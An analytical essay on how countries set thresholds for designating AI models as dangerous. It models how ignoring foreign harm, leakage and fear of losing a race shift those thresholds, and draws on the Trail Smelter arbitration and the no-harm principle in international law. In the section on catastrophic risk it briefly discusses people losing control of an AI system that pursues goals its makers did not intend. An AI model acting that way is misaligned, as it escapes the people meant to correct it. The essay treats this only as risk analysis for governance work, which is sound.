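# Harm Abroad and the Designation of Dangerous AI: National and Global Capability Thresholds

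## How leaving out harm abroad shifts a danger threshold

A designation threshold is the level of capability, or of evidence about capability, at which a developer or a government officially treats an AI model as dangerous and extra duties or restrictions begin. These may include tighter security, limits on who may use the model, or a halt to its release. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) places such thresholds where access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, the leading developers promised to set thresholds, and laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB-53 increasingly require them, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*.

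*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which combine the likelihood of an event with the severity of its harm, and describes capability as the proxy for risk that developers commonly use. But severity depends on whose harm is counted. The developer or regulator who sets the threshold is in one country, and much of the harm from a wrong decision may occur in others.

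### How the harm crosses borders

A user in one country can rent access to a model that runs in another and use it for fraud or for breaking into computers. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or a thief copies them, anyone with enough computing power can run the model anywhere. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, can reach a server on another continent as easily as a nearby one. A pathogen made with a model's help would spread regardless of where the model came from.

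When activities in one state harm people in another, lawyers call it transboundary harm. The state of origin is the one that has the risky activity in its territory or under its control, and the no-harm principle of international law requires it to try to prevent significant harm of this kind. People who work on AI policy already know this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists from several regions, describes AI as a technology that does not respect borders. National lawmakers have been slower to take this into account. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, a summary of an expert meeting in Oxford, observes that debate about the British bill had relatively neglected its international implications.

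### Two errors and a rule for weighing them

A regulator does not know for certain which models are dangerous, so any threshold it sets can produce two kinds of error. A false negative is a dangerous model that the regulator does not designate, and a false positive is a harmless model that it designates and restricts. A lower threshold produces fewer false negatives and more false positives.

Doctors face the same trade-off when they decide whether to treat a patient without a sure diagnosis. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (2023) describes how a doctor may treat for malaria when it is not very probable, because the disease kills quickly, but wants near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) restates the general rule,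 which Pauker and Kassirer published almost fifty years ago. If r is the harm of wrongly failing to act divided by the harm of wrongly acting, the doctor should act when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + r).

The rule carries over directly to AI models. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, C the worldwide cost of a false positive (lost uses, lost income, delay) and H the worldwide harm of a false negative. Leaving the model alone has an expected loss of pH. Designating it has an expected loss of (1 − p)C. A regulator who minimises the world's expected losses therefore designates when

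pH > (1 − p)C, that is, when p > C/(C + H).

This is the globally optimal threshold, which minimises expected losses when costs and harms count equally wherever they fall. If C = 1 and H = 99, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. All numbers in the worked example are illustrative. The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to C, so the choice of units does not matter.

A threshold of 1% means restricting some models that are 98% likely to be harmless. This makes sense when failing to restrict a dangerous model is much worse than restricting a harmless one. Similarly, Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

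The formula also simplifies by treating every model as either dangerous or harmless and, for now, by assuming that designation stops the harm. H must be a net figure. In the medical version, the loss from failing to act is the difference in outcome between leaving a sick patient untreated and treating that patient. Likewise, any loss from restricting a dangerous model is subtracted when calculating H.

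### What changes when one country does the counting

Published work on AI has little to offer on thresholds for individual countries, so what follows applies the medical rule to a new case. Take a country that bears a share b of the cost C and a share s of the harm H, and that ignores everything outside its borders. It compares p·sH with (1 − p)·bC, and designates when

p > bC/(bC + sH).

This nationally optimal threshold minimises expected losses to the country's own residents. It is easiest to compare with the global threshold in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. The world should designate when p/(1 − p) exceeds C/H, and the country designates when it exceeds (b/s) × (C/H). So in odds the national threshold is exactly b/s times the global one, and is laxer when b exceeds s and stricter when s exceeds b. When H is far larger than C, as it is for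 grave and unlikely harms, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, and the probability thresholds also differ by a factor of about b/s.

A country's size does not by itself affect its threshold. A small state that bears 2% of the cost and 2% of the harm sets its threshold exactly at the global one, even if its government cares nothing for anyone abroad. Elkan notes more generally that multiplying every cost by the same positive constant leaves the best decision unchanged. Ignoring harm abroad shifts the threshold only when a country's share of the cost differs from its share of the harm.

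With AI, a country's share of the benefits (b) plausibly differs from its share of the harm (s). A country that hosts a leading developer gets the profits, jobs and tax revenue, while the victims of a misused model could be anywhere. Suppose it has b = 0.8 and s = 0.1. Its threshold is then 0.8/(0.8 + 9.9), or about 7.5%, compared with the global 1%. A country that only imports models might have b = 0.05 and s = 0.25. Its threshold is 0.05/(0.05 + 24.75), or about 0.2%, because it gives up little when it restricts a harmless model and has a good deal to lose from a dangerous one.

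The shares are guesses, and the host's share of the cost is the most disputable. Foreign customers also lose when a useful model disappears. If they bore most of the cost, so that b were 0.3, the host's threshold would fall to about 2.9%.

*A Comparative Institutional Analysis of Agreements on Product Standards* (Costinot 2008) finds the same asymmetry in trade. It models two countries, each with one firm, that trade a product which pollutes where people consume it. If each government sets the standard for everything sold in its own market, it ignores the foreign firm's profits and requires the clean version even when pollution is too low to justify the expense. This error corresponds to a small b. If each government instead sets the standard for its own firm, and the other country must accept it, the government ignores pollution in the export market and requires the clean version only when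 pollution is well past the level that justifies the expense. This error corresponds to a small s. Costinot concludes that where trade in highly polluting goods is large, it is better to let the importing country set the standard.

### Foreign weight

Few governments ignore harm abroad entirely. The foreign weight, w, is how much a decision-maker counts a loss abroad compared with an equal loss at home, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (equally). In the formula, b + w(1 − b) replaces b, the country's own share of the cost, and s + w(1 − s) replaces s, its own share of the harm. If officials are required to count only domestic costs and benefits, w is 0.

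If the host country gives foreign harm and cost a tenth of the weight of its own, its threshold falls from about 7.5% to about 4.2%. Because 90% of the harm is abroad, this small weight nearly doubles the counted harm, from 0.1 to 0.19 of H, while the counted cost rises only from 0.8 to 0.82 of C. At a weight of 0.5 the threshold is about 1.6%, and at 1 it is the global 1%. In this example, most of the gap between the national and global thresholds would therefore close well before the country weighted foreigners equally.

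### Leakage

Leakage can also make a threshold lax, so a lax threshold does not prove that a government is indifferent to foreigners. Leakage is the share of harm that happens anyway because another country or developer supplies the restricted capability. If that share is L, designation prevents only (1 − L) of the harm, so (1 − L)H replaces H.

With 50% leakage and no foreign weight, the host's threshold rises from about 7.5% to 0.8/(0.8 + 4.95), or about 13.9%. A country that counts foreigners fully has a threshold of 1/(1 + 49.5) under the same leakage, or about 2%, which is twice the global figure. Its threshold is higher because its restrictions sacrifice as much as before but prevent half as much harm, so it reserves them for models that are more likely to be dangerous. If it could bring the other suppliers under the same rule, leakage would fall to zero and its threshold would return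 to 1%. As leakage approaches 100%, its threshold does too, because restrictions then prevent almost no harm.

Developers already reason this way. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic describes safety as a collective action problem, that Google DeepMind expects its protections to work for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar ones, and that OpenAI assesses the "marginal risk" of a model given what others do. Recent events show how leakage might arise between countries. In June 2026, as Fast Company Middle East recounts in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. A few weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and then published its weights. The timing is consistent with leakage, but measuring it would require comparing Kimi K3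 with the restricted models on the tasks that made those models worrying.

Environmental economists have long distinguished indifference from leakage. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, split a country's best response to a change in other countries' emissions into a free-riding effect, a leakage effect and an income effect. A country acting alone can also reduce leakage. *Optimal Unilateral Carbon Policy* finds that a region that is alone in having a climate policy does best with a mix that includes a tax on its own fuel extraction, a tax on imports and certain export rebates, because the mix limits how far activity moves elsewhere. A country that restricts its own AI developers could likewise restrict what foreign developers sell to its residents, but use in third countries would continue.

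### Fear of losing a race

A government may also hold back because it thinks restricting its own developers would give a rival the lead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes institutions that favour stronger safeguards but fear losing an advantage to others who move faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise predicts that countries will see a conflict between safety measures and domestic progress, particularly when they believe others are not taking comparable measures.

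This fear changes the formula differently from leakage. The host loses its lead whether or not the restricted model was dangerous, so designating adds a fixed loss R in both cases. The host designates when p·sH exceeds (1 − p)·bC + R, which gives a threshold of (bC + R)/(bC + sH). If R is 0.5, half the worldwide cost of a false positive, the host's threshold rises from about 7.5% to about 12.1%. Once R is as large as sH, the threshold reaches 100%, so a government that fears defeat as much as its own share of the catastrophe never designates anything. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable, and the higher threshold makes it easier to see how that could happen.

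Whether R would remain if the government gave foreigners the same weight as its own citizens depends on what the government fears. If the lead passes from one country to another, one country's loss is the other's gain, and with a foreign weight of 1 the two cancel. If the government believes that the rival would be more reckless or would use its lead to coerce others, it would count the loss as a loss to the world, and the loss would stay in the sum. Governments have an incentive to believe this of their rivals, but it may still be true.

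| Case | b | s | Foreign weight | Leakage | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World as a whole | – | – | 1 | 0 | 1% |
| Country that counts foreigners fully | any | any | 1 | 50% | about 2% |
| Host of the developer | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | about 7.5% |
| Same host, some concern for foreigners | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | about 4.2% |
| Same host, other suppliers exist | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 50% | about 13.9% |
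| Same host, fear of losing a race (R = 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | about 12.1% |
| Importer of models | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | about 0.2% |

*Illustrative thresholds for C = 1 and H = 99.*

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much of a real race between companies comes from rivalry and how much from ignoring harm to others. Three labs race from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a common limit on research, they take 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a limit chosen to serve the labs' joint interest, they take 69 months and the probability is 4.1%. Each lab goes too fast because it counts only its own share of the danger it creates and because it wants the prize for arriving early. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90%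 of the gap in risk, but the result depends on which cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the catastrophe probability at full speed is 25%.

On those figures, rivalry matters at least about as much as disregard for others. But Gan assumes how fast the labs race and then fits the strength of the contest to produce that speed, so the contest's share includes whatever the model's other forces don't explain. Labs also differ from states, because a government answers to residents who would suffer from a disaster as well as to shareholders who would profit from a lead.

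Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Both race when the risk is low, racing and mutual restraint are both stable when it is intermediate, and only restraint is stable when it is high, even without government involvement. Fudenberg and Koh think this might also hold between the United States and China, and they add that restraint is easier to sustain if the players give any weight to society's losses. But the disaster in their model ruins both players, and rivals have much less reason to hold each other back when most of the harm would fall on third countries.

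A decision-maker can also be lax because they are optimistic about the risk, however much weight they give to harm abroad. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) assumes that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm their systems do to others. A developer who puts p at 0.5% could accept the 1% threshold and still release a model that outsiders, who put p at 3%, would stop. An undesignated model is therefore weak evidence of how much weight the decision-maker gives to harm abroad, unless their estimate of p is also known.

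### From a probability to a test score

A model gets different labels under two thresholds only if its p lies between them. In the example, the host country and an ideal world regulator agree about every model below 1% and every model above 7.5%, but they disagree about a model at 4%. The expected worldwide loss is 3.96 if the model is left alone and 0.96 if it is restricted, yet the host leaves it alone. If few models lie between the two thresholds, a misplaced threshold does little damage, even if a country chose it for selfish reasons.

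If models were spread evenly over the range of p, the world would lose about 66 times as much under the host's 7.5% threshold as under a 0.2% threshold applied to the same models. The ratio is this large because the host's band is about eight times as wide as the importer's, and the loss from a typical mistake inside it is about eight times as large. This agrees with Costinot's preference for the importer's rule when the harm is large.

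No one observes p directly, so a working threshold has to refer to a test. According to Nixon and colleagues, the odds that a model is dangerous after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result, which is how many times more often dangerous models produce that result than harmless ones do. Suppose a regulator puts p at 0.5% for a new model before testing. Raising p above the global threshold of 1% takes a result about twice as common among dangerous models as among harmless ones. Raising it above the host's threshold of 7.5% takes a result about 16 times as common. If higher scores point more strongly to danger, the host will set a higher cutoff on the same test. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives an example in which a model crosses the cutoff if it succeeds 10% of the time at writing code that moves through a network and does damage there.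 A government with a higher threshold for p would wait for a higher success rate.

A threshold can also become laxer in practice while its written definition stays the same. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) simulates tests that work well up to some level of capability and beyond it detect only a tenth of what they should, perhaps because the evaluators lacked the resources to design new ones. The chance of noticing that a model has crossed the danger threshold then drops sharply. A state that cared little about harm abroad could therefore underfund testing instead of announcing a lax threshold.

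Anterola and colleagues base their thresholds on estimated harm. For each route of attack, they multiply the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, subtract the harm that would occur without AI, and adjust for how freely the developer releases the model. The harm figures depend on whose losses are counted. For cybercrime, they start from an estimate of about $500 billion in damage a year worldwide, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, compared with the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024. They warn that a threshold built on the reported losses alone would substantially understate the harm. They present their cyber parameters as illustrative, and for biological weapons, where the harm may be largest, they judge the evidence too thin to support a number.

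### AI safety as a global public good

Economists call something a public good when no one can be excluded from its benefits and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. Disease eradication and a stable climate are the usual global examples. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue that protection from dangerous AI shares these features. Each state or company can enjoy the safety that others provide, so each is tempted to contribute too little, and the total falls short of what would be best for everyone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same temptation with restrictions, where countries gain when others restrict dangerous capabilities but would prefer to keep their own advantages. In the worked example, the host bears 80% of the loss from a mistaken restriction and receives 10% of the benefit of a correct one.

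The standard argument for dealing with this problem internationally is that countries acting alone can leave out harm abroad. In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) list cross-border externalities, effects that fall on people in other countries and not on the decision-maker, among four reasons for states to cooperate on a policy. They find strong benefits from cooperation on model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management, and lower or mixed benefits for data privacy and the distribution of chips.

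Under-provision is only partial, however, since even a wholly selfish host designates models above 7.5%. Blomquist and colleagues raise the possibility of a "privileged group", a state or states with enough at stake to supply a public good whatever others do. To protect itself, a large country that bore half the cost and 40% of the harm would set its threshold at about 1.2%, close to the global optimum. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately may still provoke one another into racing. States also have a reason to keep some safety research to themselves, because it improves capabilities. The Singapore Consensus looks for safety knowledge that can be shared because it gives little competitive edge, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety.

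The public-good argument fits importing countries less well because, by the calculation that gave them a 0.2% threshold, they want too much safety. But that calculation assumed that an importer's restriction stops the harm, and usually it would not. A ban on using a model inside the country does not stop an attack launched from abroad with the same model, or an epidemic that starts elsewhere, so leakage is high. If a domestic restriction prevented only a tenth of the harm to residents, the importer's threshold would rise from about 0.2% to about 2%, and most of the danger from the models it did restrict would remain. Its residents' safety therefore depends mainly on the threshold that the state of origin chooses.

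## The Trail Smelter arbitration and the duty not to harm other states

People whose safety depends on a threshold that another country sets need some claim on that country's government. International law gives their state such a claim through the no-harm principle, which lawyers usually trace to a dispute over smoke from a Canadian smelter. The arbitrators awarded little money, but they set hourly limits on the plant's emissions, so an international body has already imposed a numerical threshold on a private company.

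### Smoke across the border

The smelter stood at Trail, British Columbia, in a gorge of the Columbia River about seven miles north of Washington State. It processed zinc and lead ores, releasing sulphur dioxide, a gas that damages crops and trees. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), the published text of the tribunal's two decisions, reports that the plant emitted about 4,700 tons of sulphur a month in 1924 and nearly 10,000 in 1930. By then the company had enlarged the plant and built two 409-foot stacks.

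J. H. Stroh, who farmed a few miles south of the border, made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that its smoke was doing damage, and paid some farmers. In early August 1928 the two governments referred the matter to the International Joint Commission, a standing body that handled border disputes under a 1909 treaty. Later that month local people formed an association whose members could not settle without its directors' consent. Private settlements then stopped, perhaps for that reason.

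In 1931 the commission put all damage up to the start of 1932 at $350,000. Its report (United Nations, 1931) proposed a trust fund for the people who had suffered losses and recommended ways to reduce the fumes. The company built plants that captured some of the sulphur. Emissions fell to 3,400 tons a month in 1932, partly because business was bad, but returned to 6,800 by 1935. The United States had already complained again, and that year the two countries signed a convention under which Canada would pay the $350,000. Three arbitrators, an American, a Canadian and a Belgian chairman, would decide whether the smelter had done further damage, what Canada owed for it, and how the plant should operate in future.

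### The decisions of 1938 and 1941

In April 1938 the tribunal awarded the United States $78,000 for damage to farmland and timber between January 1932 and October 1937. The United States had claimed about $2.1 million, including interest. Part of the difference arose because the tribunal limited what it counted as harm. It found no proof that the fumes had hurt livestock or property in the town of Northport. It also refused to compensate local businesses for income they lost because their customers had become poorer, since it considered such losses too indirect and uncertain. A regulator who estimated the harm of a false negative in this way would leave out some real losses and set too lax a threshold.

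American expert witnesses mostly blamed the fumes for the poor state of the forests, while Canadian experts blamed insects, drought, fire and careless logging. The tribunal thought both sides were sincere but rejected the one theory they shared, that surface winds carried the gas down the valley. Automatic recorders had often detected sulphur dioxide almost simultaneously at points many miles apart, which surface winds could not explain. The tribunal concluded that the gas travelled in higher air currents and came down when the air layers mixed, typically as the morning sun warmed the ground.

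The second decision, in March 1941, found no further damage after October 1937. It also made the case famous by holding that no state has the right to use its territory, or permit its use, so that fumes cause injury in another state, "when the case is of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. The tribunal held Canada responsible in international law for the smelter's conduct, although a private company ran it.

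The arbitrators knew of no earlier international decision on air pollution, so they relied mainly on disputes between American states, which had been decided in different ways. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), the US Supreme Court held that Georgia could insist on stopping fumes from smelters in Tennessee even if this did its own citizens more harm than good and brought disaster on people outside the state. Like the importing country in the worked example, a claimant with that right ignores losses elsewhere. In *Missouri v. Illinois* (1906), the Court refused to stop Illinois from polluting a shared river because Missouri did the same. The tribunal also cited a Swiss case in which one canton wanted another to remove all danger from a shooting range near their boundary. The Swiss court refused because it held that a range near a boundary needs no more precautions than one in the interior.

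The tribunal tried to give both countries equal consideration. It reasoned that an American plant might one day injure Canadians, so both governments had the same interest in seeing proven damage fairly compensated and unproven claims rejected. It wanted to protect farmers and industry without sacrificing either to the other. This approach is close to a foreign weight of 1, and a panel with a member from each country can adopt it more easily than either government could.

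### Sulphur limits for a private plant

In 1938 the tribunal did not know enough to set permanent limits on the smelter's emissions, so it set temporary ones and ordered a study, which Canada paid for. During two periods when plants were especially sensitive, the smelter could emit no more than 100 tons of sulphur a day. Two scientists, one originally chosen by each government to advise the tribunal, supervised the study for more than two years, using balloons, aircraft and new instruments.

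The final limits on emissions depended on the season, hour, wind and turbulence. They ranged from zero, when the air was still and the wind unfavourable, to 11 tons of sulphur an hour in the best conditions. The smelter also had to respond to readings from a sulphur dioxide recorder at Columbia Gardens, between the smelter and the border. If the recorder showed at least 0.3 parts per million for two consecutive 20-minute periods in the growing season, and the wind was unfavourable, the smelter had to cut its emissions by four tons an hour, or stop them if turbulence was bad. The restriction lasted until the recorder had shown 0.2 parts per million or less for three consecutive 20-minute periods. Outside the growing season, the trigger was at least 0.5 parts per million for three such periods.

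None of these triggers required proof that the smoke had hurt anyone. The award, as the United Nations published it, therefore combines two very different standards. The tribunal demanded clear and convincing evidence of serious injury before recognising a violation of another state's rights, but an instrument reading was enough to make the smelter cut its emissions for a few hours. The smelter must sometimes have cut them when no crop would have suffered. The formula for weighing errors supports a lower threshold for these cuts, because briefly reducing output by mistake does much less harm than mistakenly closing a plant. An AI regulator could likewise require extra testing on weak evidence and ban a release only on strong evidence.

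The tribunal considered the cost to the company. The United States had proposed that the smelter owe a fixed sum whenever the gas passed certain concentrations, and the tribunal refused because this would hamper the plant unnecessarily. However, the tribunal's own limits were ambiguous. About seven weeks after the decision, the two scientists pointed out that reading a limit of "zero" literally would often shut down the entire smelter, since its furnaces always leaked a little gas. They had meant the limit only for the roasting plants, and the tribunal confirmed their interpretation.

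Two further rules protected against errors in the limits. First, if the smelter obeyed every limit and still caused damage, an indemnity was due once the governments had agreed how to handle claims. Second, after 1942 either government could request a change. If the other objected, each would appoint a scientist, and if those two disagreed, they would choose a third. If they failed to choose one, the president of the American Chemical Society would do so.

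The tribunal had several advantages that an international AI regulator would lack. It dealt with one plant and one gas, instruments could measure the gas continuously, and both governments had promised to accept the result. It also never had to choose between the smelter's output and the farmers' crops, because the scientists expected better timing of emissions to largely protect both. No one has a comparable way to prevent misuse of a dangerous AI model while keeping all its benefits, so an AI threshold means giving up some of them.

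### The same smelter in American courts

In the 1930s the United States also alleged that slag, the solid waste from smelting, was reaching the Columbia River, but produced no evidence. The tribunal therefore made no finding on slag, and its limits covered only sulphur dioxide. In 2004 two members of the Confederated Tribes of the Colville Reservation sued over the slag in an American court, in *Pakootas v. Teck Cominco*. The tribes and Washington State also sued.

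The tribes and the state allege that slag and liquid waste injured natural resources in the Upper Columbia, including bottom-dwelling organisms sensitive to metals, according to a US Supreme Court filing by the smelter's present owner, Teck (2026). A district judge rejected the tribes' claim for cultural losses, which Bloomberg Law's *Teck to Face Trial For Smelt Contamination of Native Reservation* (2025) puts at $653 million. Gould (2025), writing for a federal appeals panel, reversed that decision and sent the tribes' claims for natural resource damages to trial. The Supreme Court has since asked the solicitor general, who represents the federal government there, whether the tribes can pursue damages, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Tribal River Claims*.

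This route needs no treaty and no consent from Canada. The plaintiffs rely on an American statute about hazardous waste, and they seek compensation for a kind of loss well beyond anything the tribunal valued in 1938. Victims of an AI model could similarly sue a foreign developer in their own country's courts if it has customers and assets there. They would have more trouble collecting from a developer that only publishes its weights online. In either case the suit comes after the harm, and the prospect of it affects the developer's threshold only if the developer expects to pay.

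### From smoke to a general duty

The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, extended the principle beyond pollution in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn approaching ships. The court reasoned that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. It also allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence, since a state that controls a territory controls access to most of the proof. Governments abroad would face the same difficulty in proving what a host country knew about a model.

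In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the duty in detail in its articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. The UN General Assembly has commended the articles to governments, but states have not turned them into a treaty. The articles bind states only where they restate customary law, the rules that states consistently follow and accept as legally required.

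The articles cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant transboundary harm through their physical consequences. Risk includes both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The commission explained that probability and magnitude must be considered together, which is the idea behind the product pH in the threshold formula. An activity with a 50% chance of causing 2 units of harm and one with a 0.1% chance of causing 1,000 units have the same expected harm, and the definition can cover both. "Significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious, so the bar is lower than the "serious consequence" of the Trail award.

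If an activity meets the definition, the state of origin must require the operator to obtain permission in advance. The state must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm, including harm to people and property abroad. If the assessment shows a risk of significant transboundary harm, the state must notify the states at risk, share the technical information, and wait up to six months for their response before it decides.

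The states must then consult, if any of them asks, and look for preventive measures that strike an equitable balance of interests. The articles list factors to weigh:

- how large the risk is, and whether anyone can reduce it or repair the harm
- how much the activity benefits the state of origin, compared with the potential harm to the other state
- the risk to the environment
- who is willing to pay for prevention
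- whether the activity would remain viable with those costs, or could take place elsewhere or in another way
- what standards the other state applies to similar activities of its own

The last factor resembles the reasoning in *Missouri v. Illinois*. If the talks fail, the state of origin may go ahead, but it must take the other state's interests into account. It may withhold information that is vital to national security or would reveal industrial secrets, provided it cooperates in good faith and shares what it can.

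Finally, a state must not discriminate by nationality, residence or place of injury when it gives people access to its courts and other remedies. The Nordic countries had already gone further, with a 1974 convention that treats a nuisance abroad like one at home. Non-discrimination protects foreigners well when domestic victims face the same danger. A rule for shooting ranges in the interior reflects the danger to people living nearby, so applying it near a border also protects people on the other side. But a country normally has one designation threshold for all AI models. If it chose that threshold by counting only harm at home, it could apply the threshold without discrimination and still leave out most of the harm.

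The *Pulp Mills* judgment of 2010 confirmed part of this scheme as customary law. Uruguay had authorised two mills on a river it shares with Argentina. The International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had broken its treaty duty to notify before authorising them, but that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution. Argentina got a declaration of the breach, and the mill that had already opened kept running. The court also held that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment when an industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border, but it let each state decide what the assessment must contain. A similar rule for AI would let each host country design its own tests, and weak tests would relax its threshold in practice.

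In July 2025 the court gave a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change at the request of the UN General Assembly. It concluded that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm protects the climate system as well as neighbouring territory. The standard of care is stringent because the threat is serious, though it varies with a state's capabilities. States must also regulate private emitters, and the court rejected the argument that no state can be responsible because so many contribute. The Trail case involved a single plant and a single valley, but this opinion applied the same duty when the harm has many sources and victims everywhere. It therefore matters for AI, even though advisory opinions do not bind states.

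### What due diligence demands

The no-harm principle holds states to a standard of due diligence. A state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, supervise private operators, and keep up with scientific knowledge. The greater the danger, the more care it must take. It does not have to guarantee that no harm occurs, so a disaster alone does not prove a violation. A state may also violate the duty through carelessness even if no disaster follows.

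This is weaker than a duty to adopt the globally optimal threshold, because no rule requires the state of origin to minimise the world's expected losses. It must consider the interests of other states, but it makes the final decision, and the articles do not specify how much weight those interests deserve. The duty also applies only to significant harm, so it might not cover small losses to many foreigners unless those losses are added together. The list of factors compares the benefits to the state of origin with the harm to the states in danger, but it does not mention customers in third countries who would lose a useful product, whereas the global calculation includes them.

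The selfish host country in the worked example does not restrict a model with a 4% probability of danger, although the world would. A 4% chance of disaster abroad seems well within the commission's definition of risk, so a host that took no measures against such a model would probably violate the duty. But it might satisfy the duty with a serious assessment, consultations and some safeguards, without designating the model. Due diligence therefore requires the host to give foreign harm a weight above 0, but not a full weight of 1. Even a small weight would help, since in the worked example a weight of 0.1 closes about half the gap between the host's threshold and the global one.

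### The case for applying it to AI

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a legal obligation to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. Experts disagree about the probability, but the paper puts it above zero. People might lose control of a highly capable system, and the system might pursue goals that its makers did not intend. If both happen at once, people may be unable to correct the mistake.

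Druzin and colleagues base their legal argument on the precautionary principle and the human right to life. The precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay when a possible harm is grave and irreversible. The right to life requires states to protect people's lives as well as to refrain from taking them. Druzin and colleagues conclude that the two together create a positive duty to regulate AI, although existing instruments such as the EU AI Act do not directly address extinction.

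The precautionary part is more contestable. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope. In *Pulp Mills* the court accepted that a precautionary approach might help interpret a treaty, but it refused to shift the burden of proof to Uruguay. The principle also doesn't specify how strict a government should be. Even without it, the ordinary weighing of errors leads to a low threshold for grave harms. If H were 9,999 instead of 99, the global threshold would fall to 0.01% and the selfish host's to about 0.08%. The host would still be about eight times too lax, but it would have reason to restrict almost any model with a credible chance of causing extinction.

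The right to life works well as a basis for addressing extinction because the state's own residents would be among the dead, so a court would not need to decide what the state owes to foreigners. A court would have to decide that for a smaller disaster that falls mostly abroad. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, took the view that states must also protect people abroad from direct and reasonably foreseeable threats to life that arise from activities on their territory. The United States, which hosts several of the leading developers, has long maintained that the treaty applies only to people within its territory and jurisdiction. The no-harm principle avoids this dispute because it deals specifically with harm in other states.

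Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that international legal efforts to regulate AI are urgently needed, given technology leaders' warnings about its dangers. Harold Hongju Koh was the US State Department's legal adviser from 2009 to 2013, and Beatrice Walton had earlier applied the law of transboundary harm to liability for low-intensity cyberattacks. The warnings they cite could also matter under existing law. Albania was responsible in *Corfu Channel* because it must have known about the mines, and a government whose own developers publicly call their products dangerous would find it hard to claim that it did not know of the danger.

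The no-harm principle fits AI in other ways too. A frontier developer works from a known place, under a government that can license, inspect or stop it. The commission's definition of risk covers improbable disasters, which are the main reason to worry about the most capable models. If the 2001 articles applied, a government would have to authorise such a model before release, assess the danger to people abroad and consult their governments.

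These steps would need adjusting for AI. A factory on a river endangers one or two neighbours, but a model with public weights could endanger every state, and the state of origin cannot negotiate separately with all of them. Six months is also a long time when developers release new models several times a year. And a government would withhold a detailed account of how a model could help someone make a weapon, for security reasons. A common forum of states, with agreed tests and confidential reporting, could serve the purpose of notification better than the procedure in the articles.

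### Does the duty reach software?

The no-harm principle developed mainly through disputes about smoke, rivers and other physical damage, and the 2001 articles expressly require physical consequences. The commission wanted to exclude harm from things such as a country's monetary policy. Large-scale fraud committed with an AI model would be hard to fit under the articles for the same reason.

However, an epidemic or a wrecked power grid is a physical harm, and the articles protect people and property as well as the environment. *Corfu Channel* did not concern the environment, and its rule refers to the rights of other states in general. That breadth offers a response to the possible objection that releasing software has no physical effect abroad in itself. The extension is therefore most convincing for biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and least convincing for financial loss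 or political manipulation.

States also dispute whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts with information technology, but it presented this as a voluntary norm. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands accept a legal duty. The United States told the United Nations in 2021 that it had not found the state practice needed to support a general legal obligation, and Britain, Israel and New Zealand have expressed similar doubts. The US position matters particularly for AI because a rule the United States rejects will not by itself change the thresholds it sets.

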